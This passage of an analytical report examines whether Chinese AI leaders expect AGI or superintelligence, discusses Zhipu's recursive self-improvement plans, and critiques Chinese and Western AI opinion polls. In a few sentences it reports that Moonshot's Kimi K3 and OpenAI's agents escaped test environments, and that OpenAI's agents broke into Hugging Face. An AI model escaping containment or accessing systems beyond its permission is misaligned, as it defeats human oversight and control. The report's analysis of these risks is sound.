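His engineers found that the agent got stuck more often because it didn't know why performance had dropped than because it couldn't write code, which was rarely the problem. It could tell from a 20% fall in throughput that something was wrong, but not where, and a full test took hours. So they gave it quick checks on small parts of the system, which showed whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going and which option worked best under which conditions. In one case the agent traced a delay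 to code that held a lock while data was moving. Fixing this cut the overhead from more than 30% to less than 1%.

People still set the goals, built the checks and reviewed every high-risk change. The work made the model cheaper and faster to run but no more intelligent. For the loop to become recursive self-improvement in the full sense, Zhipu would have to use the savings to train a better model, which would then have to find improvements that the first one had missed. Some gains, such as removing a 30% overhead, can also be made only once.

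Zhipu has told investors that it intends to close this loop. About a week before Tang's post, it raised 33.5 billion yuan and set aside 60% of it for recursive self-improvement. Each generation of its GLM models would train in environments built by the previous generation, on data that models had produced and checked, though people would still inspect samples. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by early November Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI, and one that could create new risks for human oversight.

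### The other companies

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek speaks in public much less than Tang does. Apart from the leaked transcript of May 2026, some of the evidence for his commitment to AGI comes from Tang, a competitor. In his January letter, Tang recalls that the two men talked in 2023, when Liang was starting his company, and that he didn't realise then how devoted Liang was to AGI. Tang says DeepSeek's later success made Zhipu realise that short-term gains had distracted it. His account is a second-hand memory of a conversation about three years old, so it is better evidence of how DeepSeek began than of what Liang expects now.

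Alibaba has named superintelligence as its goal. In a September 2025 speech, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI now looked certain but was only a starting point. He said the final aim was a superintelligence that surpasses people and can improve itself.

Researchers at Alibaba and Tencent talk more about obstacles. On 10 January 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, and ChinaTalk translated parts of the discussion. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Tencent, asked whether China could make the machines needed to produce advanced chips. He was more worried about a shortage of people willing to take big risks. In his view, Chinese researchers quickly master a method once someone has proved that it works, but avoid problems such as long-term memory and continual learning, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. Lin Junyang,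 the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, pointed to America's much greater computing power.

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, also gave a keynote at the summit. A company's appearance at an event named after AGI is weak evidence of what it expects, since its competitors were there too.

### Do Chinese companies expect AGI but not superintelligence?

Some of these differences would make sense if the leaders of Chinese AI companies expected someone to build AGI but didn't expect it to lead to superintelligence.

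The second half is harder to establish, because a founder who never mentions superintelligence may still expect it. A founder may also make superintelligence a goal without being confident of reaching it.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | How it bears on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Eddie Wu, Alibaba | AGI is a starting point and superintelligence is the goal | Contradicts the second half |
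| January 2026 | Yao Shunyu, Tencent | Chinese researchers prefer methods that others have proved | Fits a modest outlook, but doesn't address superintelligence |
| May 2026 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Devoted to AGI, according to a leaked transcript | Supports the first half |
| July 2026 | Yan Junjie, MiniMax | Will take no salary until his company reaches AGI | Supports the first half |
| July 2026 | Tang Jie, Zhipu | The path from AGI to superintelligence is irreversible | Contradicts the second half |
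| September 2026 | Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories | An existential threat looks distant | Weak support for the second half |

The claim is wrong as a generalization about Chinese companies. The heads of Alibaba and Zhipu, two of the country's leading developers, have both said that AI will go beyond AGI. There are too few statements from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent to show whether their leaders expect superintelligence. The engineers could also have made their remark while expecting superintelligence, if they think it will come late or be safe.

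The claim also depends on everyone drawing the line between AGI and superintelligence in the same place. Wu defines AGI as having human-level cognitive abilities, while Tang defines it as equalling all of humanity. The Chinese commentators Yang Yanqing and An Xu say a superintelligence must outperform organisations of tens of thousands of top experts (Yicai Global, *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, August 2026). A system that met Tang's definition of AGI might also meet their definition of superintelligence. A foreign reader who learns only that Zhipu is "pursuing AGI" will therefore underestimate what Tang means by it.

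Yang and An are less sure than Tang that the next step will follow. They list recursive self-improvement as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, along with more computing power, new model designs and large groups of cooperating agents. But they warn that errors can build up when AI learns from AI-generated data that nobody has checked against the real world, a particular problem for Zhipu's plan. They also think investors may lose patience if the returns don't justify the cost. They see little scientific value in predicting when a "singularity" will arrive.

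Tang's changing vocabulary would also make a keyword count unreliable. He wrote about continual learning and "autonomous evolution" in January, "self-evolving" AI in July, and recursive self-improvement in September, so a search for the last term alone would miss the July letter. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint cites Zilan Qian's view that many people in the West underestimate China's progress in this area, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work differently.

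### How the builders talk about danger

Five days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, reporters at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai asked Eric Xu, the company's rotating chairman, about such American appeals. He said American developers might see risks that Chinese developers cannot, because American models are more powerful. According to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, he suggested that Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks". He then called for a balance between developing AI and managing its risks.

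Huawei published the exchange on 5 October. The Chinese version reported by the technology site IT之家 is a little firmer. In it, Chinese companies "need to" speed up, rather than "may need to", and might then feel the same way as the leading American ones.

The official replies to Amodei had implied that the Americans were making the dangers up, but Xu didn't accuse them of that. If he is right that the risks become apparent only in more capable models, Chinese developers should grow more worried as their models improve. But his advice to speed up follows only if they can't learn about the risks in any other way, and they could study the American incidents. Chinese models may also be closer to the danger than he suggested, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment the month before.

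The engineers who told the *Wall Street Journal* that an existential threat seemed remote also pointed to the American lead and described the technology as still in its infancy. Their comments show that some people at leading laboratories hold this view, but the newspaper doesn't name them or say how many there were, so it's unclear how common the view is. In the same report, carried by Mint, Qian says that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of assessing AI's effects on society.

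DeepSeek has published a more immediate warning. According to the Bloomberg column, a recent paper co-written by Liang describes the behaviour of AI agents as potentially "untrustworthy". This is a useful admission from a company that builds such systems, but one word is weak evidence of what Liang fears. Security engineers routinely treat a component as untrusted if it might be faulty or controlled by an attacker, and limit what it can access. They would do that for an agent that might delete files as well as for one that might try to escape.

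In his July letter, Tang says that research on aligning superintelligence has to advance together with the effort to build it. He wants to write ethics, social norms and Chinese law into a model's values as basic axioms, and he promises money for mechanistic interpretability. *Mint* puts this at billions of dollars, but Tang wrote of resources on the order of ten billion without naming a currency. If he meant yuan, that would be roughly $1.4 billion, still a very large sum for this kind of research.

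His two promises partly conflict. Under "Fully Self Training", the system would change its own code faster than human engineers could, while interpretability researchers would be trying to understand a model that kept changing. The secure test environment is supposed to contain the danger in the meantime, but Kimi K3 and OpenAI's agents both got out of environments meant to contain them.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, told the All-In Summit in September that nobody in China talks about AI doom and that the Chinese discussion is much more realistic, according to IT之家. The first claim is false, because Zeng Yi has warned about human extinction. Huang was also arguing that AI safety needs no new laws, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI developers slowed down.

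### A study of AI researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026, includes a few remarks about China from people who build or study AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, about 14%. The interviews, held in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. They covered whether AI would automate AI research, what might limit the process, what risks it would bring and how governments should respond.

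They found seven participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at a "frontier" AI company, which the study defines as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at non-profits. Field alone developed the categories for analysing the interviews, so the study doesn't show whether a second person would have sorted the answers the same way. For the charts, the team had the AI model Claude classify each participant's position from a transcript.

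Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Views divided most clearly between companies and universities. People at frontier companies said they regularly discussed recursive improvement and that their managers encouraged it. Academics were more sceptical, and some thought the subject could damage a career.

The study has only a short passage on China. Participants who knew Chinese AI research communities reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China said that when he raised the subject on Weibo, people didn't think it was possible, or thought it was "years ahead". He described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and interested in making money. Several Europeans, particularly from Germany and Britain, described similar scepticism in their own countries, and one contrasted it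 with Silicon Valley's mindset. Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative because they have so little data.

This passage can't support a claim about Chinese developers. Weibo users are not AI researchers, and believing that an intelligence explosion is years away is different from believing that it can't happen. The professor doesn't seem to have shared the scepticism he reported. Elsewhere in the study, he predicts that people will become the bottleneck in AI research and that companies will try to remove them "by all means".

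In 16 of the 25 interviews, at least one participant also doubted explosive growth for technical reasons, although only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. The study therefore gives more reason to think that Silicon Valley's frontier companies are unusual than that China is. Its interviews took place almost a year before Tang's July letter, so they can't show what Chinese developers think now.

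### Belief, investors and politics

Tang's July letter came out three days after some early shareholders became free to sell their Zhipu shares. The company's market value had passed HK$1 trillion in June, but National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, put it at about HK$731 billion on 12 July. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, had written to his staff on 10 July about recent swings in the market and promised to take no salary until the company reached AGI. The newspaper said both companies faced new questions from investors as restrictions on selling their shares expired.

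Both letters were nominally internal, but Tang addressed his to everyone who cares about the future of AI as well as to his employees. He also announced the September result on X, which is blocked in mainland China.

Giving up his salary is a small sacrifice for Yan, who owns a large part of a listed company, and nobody has agreed on a test for when he could start taking it again. He also promised 4% of the company's shares to long-serving staff over four years and another 1% to support open-source developers. At MiniMax's market value that week, these shares were worth about HK$4.2 billion. The promise shows that he is serious about keeping his staff, but he could have made it for the same reason if he expected MiniMax to become only a profitable software business.

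Recruitment gives founders another reason to talk about AGI. Tang wrote in January that a company sometimes has to look for people with bold enough dreams, and that an ambitious goal may decide half of its success. He had set up a department, X-Lab, to attract young researchers to experimental work. If Yao is right that China lacks people willing to take such risks, a founder who promises to build AGI may find them more easily than one who promises better office software. The promise can still be sincere, and the people it attracts may push the company further towards AGI.

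Political motives are easier to see in the wording. Tang says that AI must serve human welfare and national strategy, and that Zhipu's work should help protect national security. He also writes that a few people should not own frontier AI or be able to withdraw it under their own rules, which reads like a reply to American restrictions. A Chinese founder has good reason to write this whatever he expects from the technology.

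Xu has a commercial interest in faster development because Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment. But on the day of his remark, he also said Huawei couldn't make enough of this equipment to meet demand, so he had little need to attract more customers at the time.

The companies' spending is better evidence of what they expect than their founders' writing. Zhipu has committed to investors that it will put 20 billion yuan into recursive self-improvement, and a listed company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. But the September result shows that this work can pay for itself by making models cheaper to run, so a company that doesn't believe in superintelligence could still fund it. The interpretability funding would be better evidence of what Tang believes, because it would bring in little revenue soon and he would have much less reason to spend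 it if he didn't expect models powerful enough to be dangerous.

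## What do Chinese people say about AI in surveys?

In spring 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 32 countries whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 85% agreed, compared with 44% in Western Europe and 38% in the United States, according to Malay Mail (2026). Other pollsters have also found Chinese respondents much more positive about AI than American ones.

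But Ipsos asked about products people can already buy. Someone who likes a translation app may never have thought about the superintelligence that Tang Jie and Zeng Yi discuss, or may dread it. Most polls of the Chinese public share this limit, so they are much better evidence of how people feel about today's AI than of how they feel about AGI.

### The main polls

Ipsos has repeated its AI survey every year since 2022. The 2025 results appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics. In China, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by nine percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, give the 2022 figure as 78%, which implies a figure of about 87% in 2025. The 2026 figure of 85% is too close to that to count as a decline. Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for 2025 but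 may not have included them in its own published reports.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about trust in AI. KPMG's short summary for China, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), gives the results but not the full wording of the questions. An essay in the magazine Asterisk on the origins of China's enthusiasm for AI quotes some Chinese and American figures from the same research. In November 2025 the public relations company Edelman released a poll on whether people welcome greater use of AI. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reports the poll's main result but does not describe the sample.

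King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) offers a recent comparison on jobs, although its survey covered only Britain. The last figure in the table comes from a video by Xinhua, the state news agency, titled *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026).

Quotation marks in the table show a pollster's own wording, and the other entries paraphrase the reported result. Sample sizes for international polls are totals for all countries. A dash means the source gives no comparable figure.

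| Date | Pollster | Sample | Question | China | US or Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Corvino and Li | 1,028 students at two Beijing universities | "AI will do more good than harm for society" | 80% agree | – |
| March–April 2025 | Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | 23,216 adults, 30 countries | "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks" | About 87% agree | US: under 45%, according to Asterisk |
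| Published 2025 | University of Melbourne and KPMG | 48,340 people, 47 countries | Willing to trust AI | 68% | – |
| Published 2025 | Same study | Same | AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 10% | – |
| Published 2025 | Same study, in Asterisk | Same | Willing to trust AI at work | 73% | US: 52% |
| November 2025 | Edelman, in Semafor | – | Embrace greater use of AI | 54% | US: 17% |
| March–April 2026 | Ipsos, in Malay Mail | 23,532 adults, 32 countries | More benefits than drawbacks, as in 2025 | 85% | US: 38%; Western Europe: 44% |
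| March–April 2026 | Same survey | Same | AI products and services make me excited | 83% | US: 33%; Western Europe: 38% |
| April 2026 | King’s College London | British public, one of four groups surveyed | Worried about AI's economic impacts | – | Britain: about 70% |
| Published September 2026 | Unnamed, in Xinhua | – | AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69% | – |

The gap between Chinese and American views of AI depends heavily on the question. It is 21 percentage points for trust in AI at work, 37 for embracing greater use of it, 47 for seeing a net benefit and 50 for excitement, so comparing the two publics on excitement alone makes them look most different.

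Comparison with the United States alone also makes China look more unusual than it is. In 2026, an average of 55% of people worldwide saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, compared with 85% in China, 70% in Malaysia and 38% in the United States. Use of AI at work follows a similar pattern. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 72% of employees in emerging economies use it regularly, compared with 49% in advanced ones.

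### What each question measures

Trust in AI, excitement about it, belief in its net benefit and worry about jobs are separate opinions, and one person can hold almost any combination of them without contradiction. For example, a bookkeeper in Chengdu who uses a chatbot every day might think AI does more good than harm and rely on it for routine letters, yet feel no excitement about it and expect her firm to need fewer bookkeepers. A pollster would count her as an optimist on benefit and trust, and a pessimist on excitement and jobs.

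In the Melbourne study, only 10% of Chinese respondents thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, but 67% were concerned about negative outcomes. At least 57% therefore had mixed views, as they were concerned but did not think the risks were greater. Many had reason for concern from experience, since 51% had suffered or seen a negative outcome and 62% reported inaccurate results. Citing only one of the first two figures could make the Chinese public seem either untroubled by AI or anxious about it.

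KPMG reports that 63% of Chinese respondents thought AI regulation was necessary and 69% considered current safeguards sufficient. Someone could hold both views by wanting rules and believing China already has them. But only 49% were aware of any AI regulations or policies in their country. If all these figures cover the same respondents, at least 20% were satisfied with the safeguards without knowing of any such rules. They were presumably expressing confidence in the authorities more than judging AI law.

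"Trust" is the hardest of the four to interpret. Stanford HAI explains that the Melbourne researchers asked employees whether they rely on AI's output when making decisions and are comfortable giving it the information it needs. This describes a working habit, which can be a bad one, so a more careful workforce might have scored lower on trust. Among Chinese employees, 78% had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 73% had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

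Asterisk argues more broadly that questions about benefits, trust and acceptance can't separate people who are glad about AI from people who think it is inevitable and are afraid of missing out. It compares AI to learning English, which many Chinese people called beneficial because it stood for modernity and the future, even if they rarely used it. On this view, a person who says AI is beneficial may mean only that ignoring it would be dangerous.

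This objection applies well to the net-benefit question and fairly well to the trust question, but less well to the excitement question. A frightened person has an obvious reason to call AI important or useful, but less reason to say it excites them, and 83% of Chinese respondents said it did. Some of them may also have been nervous, because Ipsos asks about nervousness separately and people can agree with both statements. Stanford HAI found that excitement and nervousness are not closely related across countries. In 2025, China was among the countries with the highest excitement, and fewer than half of its respondents said AI products made them nervous.

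Survey answers about jobs are much less positive, though they again depend on the wording of the question. In Ipsos's 2025 data, people in China were more hopeful than Americans and Europeans that AI would improve both their own jobs and the job market. But in Tencent's survey that year, nearly 80% of Chinese internet users worried that AI would devalue their skills, and Asterisk cites a figure of 49% who believed that AI would replace jobs. A person could hold all these views if they expected AI to improve work for people who keep up with it and cause problems for everyone else.

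In Britain, about seven in ten people worry about AI's economic effects and six in ten think it will eliminate more jobs than it creates, according to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*. Half expect something worse than a normal recession. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, Stanford HAI reports. None of these questions matches the Tencent one, so the answers don't show which country worries most. But they suggest that the Chinese lead in optimism shrinks, and may disappear, when pollsters ask about losing livelihoods.

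Naming a particular danger in the question can change survey results in the same way. In a 2018 survey of 8,000 people in China by the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent's research arm, 76.3% saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy, though respondents also believed AI had great potential (Soo, 2018, *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China*). By contrast, Sixth Tone's *Young Chinese Have Almost No Concerns About AI, Survey Finds* reports that the research institute of the social app Soul found young people were mostly interested in how to make money from generative AI. A young person could easily have shown little concern in the Soul survey and still called AI a privacy threat in the CCTV and Tencent one.

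### Xinhua's 69 percent

Xinhua's video of 6 September 2026 attributes its figure to "a recent survey" but doesn't give the pollster, date, sample or question, so viewers can't check it. The video suggests that the optimism may come from practical benefits in daily life, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change.

The 69% figure is plausible. It is well below the 85% that Ipsos found a few months earlier, but a middle option such as "about equal" could account for the difference. It is also compatible with KPMG's finding that 10% thought the risks were greater, since the other 21% could have been undecided or seen a balance. This doesn't show which survey the 69% came from.

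KPMG's summary contains a 69% figure, but it is the share of people who considered current safeguards sufficient. Readers looking for Xinhua's source could easily confuse the two. Xinhua doesn't seem to have chosen its figure to make the public look as enthusiastic as possible, since it could have used the Ipsos result for that. Until someone identifies the survey behind Xinhua's 69%, the figure shouldn't be used to measure a trend or to compare China with another country.

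### The survey of Tsinghua and Peking University students

Corvino and Li collected the most detailed Chinese answers about advanced AI by surveying 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University between 18 and 20 April 2024. Many graduates of these two universities go on to influential careers, so the students' views matter disproportionately to policy, but they don't represent those of the Chinese public.

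Corvino and Li recruited participants through online platforms called "Treehole" (树洞), which only current students of each university can use. They paid each participant a random amount between 3 and 20 yuan through the messaging app WeChat. They also asked which university participants attended and checked internet addresses to exclude outsiders. About 60% of respondents were men. Neither university publishes its gender ratio, but the researchers estimated from indirect sources that the share of men among all students was similar, so they did not reweight the answers.

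Much of the survey's wording came from American polls, especially one by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Most of those polls dated from 2023, a year earlier, when the open letter calling for a pause in AI development was still in the news. "Transformative AI" had no natural Chinese equivalent, so the survey used "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能) instead.

| Statement or question | Agree | Neutral or unsure | Disagree | American result on a similar question |
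|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 12% | 7% | 35% saw more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, 2022) |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 9% | 6% | 82%, 70% and 55% in three polls |
| Large-scale AI development should pause for at least six months worldwide | 35% | 21% | 43% | 58–61% (YouGov); 51% (Rethink Priorities) |
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 26% | 14% | 61% | – |
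| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% | 18% | 33% | 67% thought it at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 19% | 64% | 44% thought human extinction from AI very or somewhat likely (YouGov) |

The students were about as optimistic as the Chinese public in the Ipsos polls. More men (83%) than women (76%) expected AI to do more good than harm.

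Support for regulation was the most lopsided result, at 85.31%. The article's executive summary misprints this figure as 31% and the 60.7% on cooperation as 7%, apparently because the digits before the decimal point dropped out.

Like these students, Americans strongly support regulating AI. In a poll from November 2022, 82% of American adults wanted government regulation of AI. The lowest American figure, 55%, was for a much more specific proposal, a new federal agency modelled on the one that approves medicines. Corvino and Li deliberately didn't name an agency, so their question was closer to the one that got 82%.

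The two countries differ more over a pause. Most Americans in both polls supported one, but more students opposed it than supported it. The shares of students who wanted the government to regulate AI and who opposed a pause add up to more than 128%, so at least 28% held both views. Holding both is close to the official Chinese position, which calls for controls on AI but not for slower development.

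Zeng Yi's institutes ran an online survey about the pause letter in 2023 and also found much more support for a broad principle than for restrictions that would stop people's work. Corvino and Li report that 27.4% of respondents wanted a pause of six months or more for models that surpass GPT-4, while 5.65% wanted to halt all research into large models for six months. If those were alternative answers to one question, about 33% wanted some kind of pause, nearly the same as among the students. But 90.81% agreed that an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model used in social services.

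Corvino and Li conclude that students consider cooperation with the United States necessary for safe AI, but their survey question doesn't quite establish this. The 26% of students who agreed that AI will be developed safely without cooperation might still welcome it for other reasons, and some who disagreed may think AI will be unsafe whatever governments do. The result is good evidence that most students didn't expect AI to be developed safely without cooperation, and weaker evidence that they wanted a particular kind of agreement with Washington.

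Half the students thought AI would one day be more intelligent than people. Tsinghua students were less likely to think so than Peking University students, although they reported more familiarity with AI. The American figure of 67% includes everyone who thought it "moderately likely". Some people with that opinion would probably have chosen "neutral" on the students' scale, so the real difference between the students and the Americans could be quite small.

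Americans were less worried than the Chinese students about how AI would affect them personally. Corvino and Li used Rethink Priorities' exact wording to ask students how much they worried in daily life about AI's effects on them. About 49% were mostly unworried and 31% were worried, while 72% of respondents in the American survey worried little or not at all. Americans were more pessimistic about what AI would do to society, but the Chinese students seem to have thought more about what it would do to them. The students were also about to enter the job market, which makes it hard to compare them with adults of all ages.

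### How AI could rank last and existential risk third

The students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people intend, last among the likely causes of human extinction. But when Corvino and Li asked which AI risks concerned them most, existential risk came third overall, behind surveillance and misinformation and ahead of political tension, inequality and bias. It was the second most common first choice.

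These results can be consistent because the questions compare different things. The first compares AI with other possible causes of human extinction, while the second compares extinction with other kinds of harm from AI. For example, a student might put the chance of extinction this century at 2% from nuclear war, 1% from a pandemic and 0.5% from AI (these figures are invented). That student would rank AI last of the three, but might still find a 0.5% chance of everyone dying more concerning than the near certainty that some hiring software will be biased.

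The first question was also about likelihood and the second about concern, which depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A person can therefore worry more about the less likely of two outcomes.

The categories in the two questions also differ, because only the first question was limited to misaligned AI. If an AI system helped someone design a deadly virus, a student could count the result under "pandemics" in the first question and under "existential risk" in the second. A nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning could also be classified differently in the two questions.

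Existential risk also ranked higher by first choices than overall, which suggests that students were split: some ranked it first, but enough others ranked it low that misinformation placed above it overall. Many of those who ranked it first may have been among the 17% who agreed that AI could threaten the human race.

Chinese students are not unusual in ranking AI last among causes of extinction. American adults did the same when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question in 2023. The ranking also doesn't show how large the gaps are, since AI would come last whether students thought it almost as dangerous as a pandemic or a thousand times less dangerous.

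### Surveys about AGI and extinction

There is little survey data on what Chinese people think about AGI, superintelligence or extinction. In 2025 Ipsos tracked agreement with 11 statements about AI, none of which mentioned human-level AI. The one with the longest time horizon was about changes to daily life in the next three to five years. KPMG's figures for China cover present benefits, misinformation, regulation and work. The Stanford report includes public forecasts for 2040, among them the chance of a transformative technological event, but presents them as the views of the American public.

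For Chinese respondents, the closest substitutes are the student survey and Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey on strong AI. Among the students, 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race, while 68% of Zeng and Sun's respondents said that strong AI poses an existential risk.

Much of that gap probably comes from differences between the questions. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, a category that includes superintelligence, so their respondents only had to judge how dangerous such a machine would be. The students were asked about AI in general, and half of them either doubted that it would ever surpass people or weren't sure. The student question also mixed worry with possibility, since it asked how worried people were, but Corvino and Li report the answers as agreement or disagreement that a threat was possible. A student who considered extinction possible but remote might have answered either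 way.

Corvino and Li also misreport when respondents to the earlier survey expected strong AI. They correctly note that most respondents, 76% by their account, thought it could be achieved, but they add that around 90% expected it only after 2120. That share actually includes everyone who gave any date, and the most popular answer was 2050.

These surveys are now old for such a fast-moving subject. The students answered nine months before DeepSeek released R1, and more than two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and *Qiushi* wrote about a threat to human survival. Ipsos's 2026 figures are more recent, but the 85% who approve of AI products could hold almost any opinion about what should come after them.

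## How far can the survey results be trusted?

In September 2026 the American pollster Gallup reported a higher Chinese figure than Ipsos's 85%. According to ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), 93% of respondents in China expected AI to help people in their country, and the same share expected it to improve their own daily lives. The United States was one of only three places where negative views prevailed.

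Gallup put these questions only to people who had heard of AI. If, hypothetically, that was 80% of Chinese adults and the rest had no opinion, about 74% of all adults would be positive. ABC Color gives margins of error of 2.2 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the country. These margins account only for random variation in who was sampled, not for errors from an unrepresentative sample, misunderstood questions or answers that didn't reflect people's real opinions.

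### Who answers the questions

China was the only one of the 140 countries and territories in Gallup's 2025 survey where it used a web questionnaire, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). Gallup sent the questionnaire to commercial panels of people who had signed up to take surveys, as it had in 2023. Elsewhere it interviewed people face to face (93 countries and territories) or by telephone (46). The AI questions belong to the 2026 round of the same world poll, so Gallup may well have used such a panel again. Ipsos also polls China online, and it cautions in its standard note that its Chinese samples are more urban, educated and affluent than the population.

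The use of an online panel probably makes the Chinese results too favourable, because such a panel contains too many of the people who know AI best. In Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026), better-educated people were more likely to have heard a lot about AI in every country surveyed, as were younger and richer people in nearly all of them. ABC Color reports that people who use AI more often were generally much more positive about it. The bias isn't certain, though, because people in several rich Western countries use AI heavily but also worry a lot about it.

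The people the panels miss may also be unsure about AI rather than hostile to it. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that a median of 34% in middle-income countries were not sure how AI would affect the number of jobs, compared with 22% in high-income ones. Pew did not survey China for either report.

Gallup tries to make its Chinese web panel more representative. It sets quotas for age, gender, region and education, then compares the respondents with people in its earlier Chinese surveys to estimate how likely each kind of person is to be in the panel. It gives more weight to the kinds of people who are rarely in it. This helps, but a 60-year-old farmer who joins an online panel may not think like his neighbours who never would. Interviewing more people doesn't solve the problem either. Gallup had more than 3,000 Chinese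 respondents in 2025, and Lloyd's Register Foundation still warns against treating the uncertainty in such a sample as a normal margin of error.

If the people missing from a survey panel are less favourable to AI, the survey will overstate national support. In an invented example, a panel represents half of China's population, and 85% of that half are favourable to AI, compared with 60% of the other half. The national figure is then 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 60 = 72.5%. If 45% of Americans are favourable, the gap between the two countries falls from 40 points to 27.5.

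The use of urban, educated panels in China is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Chinese and American views of AI. In Ipsos's 2026 survey, 85% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% of Americans. If the Chinese panel represents only half the population and nobody in the other half shares that view, the national figure would still be 42.5%. This conclusion depends on the panel representing at least half the population.

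Low response rates also limit how far Western samples can be trusted. Gallup's median response rate in 17 northern and western European countries was 3% in 2025. Nobody knows whether the people who took part felt differently about AI from those who didn't, so any resulting error could skew the European figures in either direction.

### Habits of answering

Ipsos asks people whether they agree with statements, and some people tend to agree with any statement they are given. If that habit is more common in China, it would inflate both reported excitement and reported nervousness about AI there. In 2025, fewer than half of Ipsos's Chinese respondents said AI products made them nervous, so fewer than half can have been agreeing with everything.

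Respondents who agree with every statement also have little effect on the gap. If they made up 20% of the Chinese sample and 5% of the American one (invented shares), removing them would lower the 2026 figures for net benefit to about 81% and 35% and shrink the gap by less than a point. Most of the students at Tsinghua and Peking University didn't agree with everything, since 64% rejected the idea that AI could threaten the human race.

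A habit of choosing extreme answers matters even less here, because it turns "agree" into "strongly agree" and pollsters usually add the two together. It would, however, distort comparisons of average scores or of the share of respondents who feel strongly.

The answer options can make a much bigger difference. Pew asks whether people are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. A median of only 14% in high-income countries and 13% in middle-income ones were mainly excited. Ipsos asks people whether they agree that AI excites them, without having them weigh this against their worries, and 83% of its Chinese respondents agreed. Pew's question would almost certainly produce a much lower Chinese figure. It would also lower the American one, so its effect on the gap is unclear.

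### What "AI", "trust" and "risk" mean to respondents

Gallup tested its AI questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain in late 2025. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that participants mostly took "AI" to mean chatbots, and that some South Africans called all of it "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup now describes common uses and names tools familiar in each country.

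None of the test interviews took place in China. Answers to a question that names popular Chinese chatbots might partly reflect national pride, which would raise the result. If Chinese respondents also think of chatbots when they hear "AI", their answers are even weaker evidence of their views on AGI than the wording suggests.

Answers about "trust" are harder to interpret. A translator can use 信任, which means trust in a person or institution, or 相信, which is closer to believing that something is true. A respondent could believe a chatbot's answer about train times without placing any deeper trust in it, so a question using 相信 would probably get higher scores. Biały and colleagues also found that confidence in AI can depend on trust in the institutions around it. A Chinese respondent who says she trusts AI may partly mean that she trusts the authorities to keep it under control, or she may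 say so partly because she thinks she should.

"Risk" is usually translated as 风险, a word that also appears in advice to investors and suggests something manageable. The stronger word 危险 means "danger". Even with the same views of AI, fewer people would probably agree that it is dangerous than that it carries risks. Pollsters can detect such wording effects by giving different translations to randomly chosen halves of a sample.

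### Question order

The order of questions can push a survey result either way. Someone who has just answered a question about lost jobs is likely to judge AI more harshly than someone who has just been asked about medicine. If a pollster uses the same order in every country, much of this effect should cancel out when comparing countries, but not when comparing different pollsters' figures.

The order of the questions may have affected the student survey's results. If the students answered the questions in the order in which Corvino and Li report them, they ranked the likely causes of human extinction just before saying whether AI could threaten humanity. Having just compared AI with nuclear war, they may have found it less alarming, so the 17% who saw a threat may be too low. Two questions later, they chose the AI risks that concerned them most. Having recently thought about extinction may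 have led more of them to choose existential risk, which came third.

### How a list experiment works

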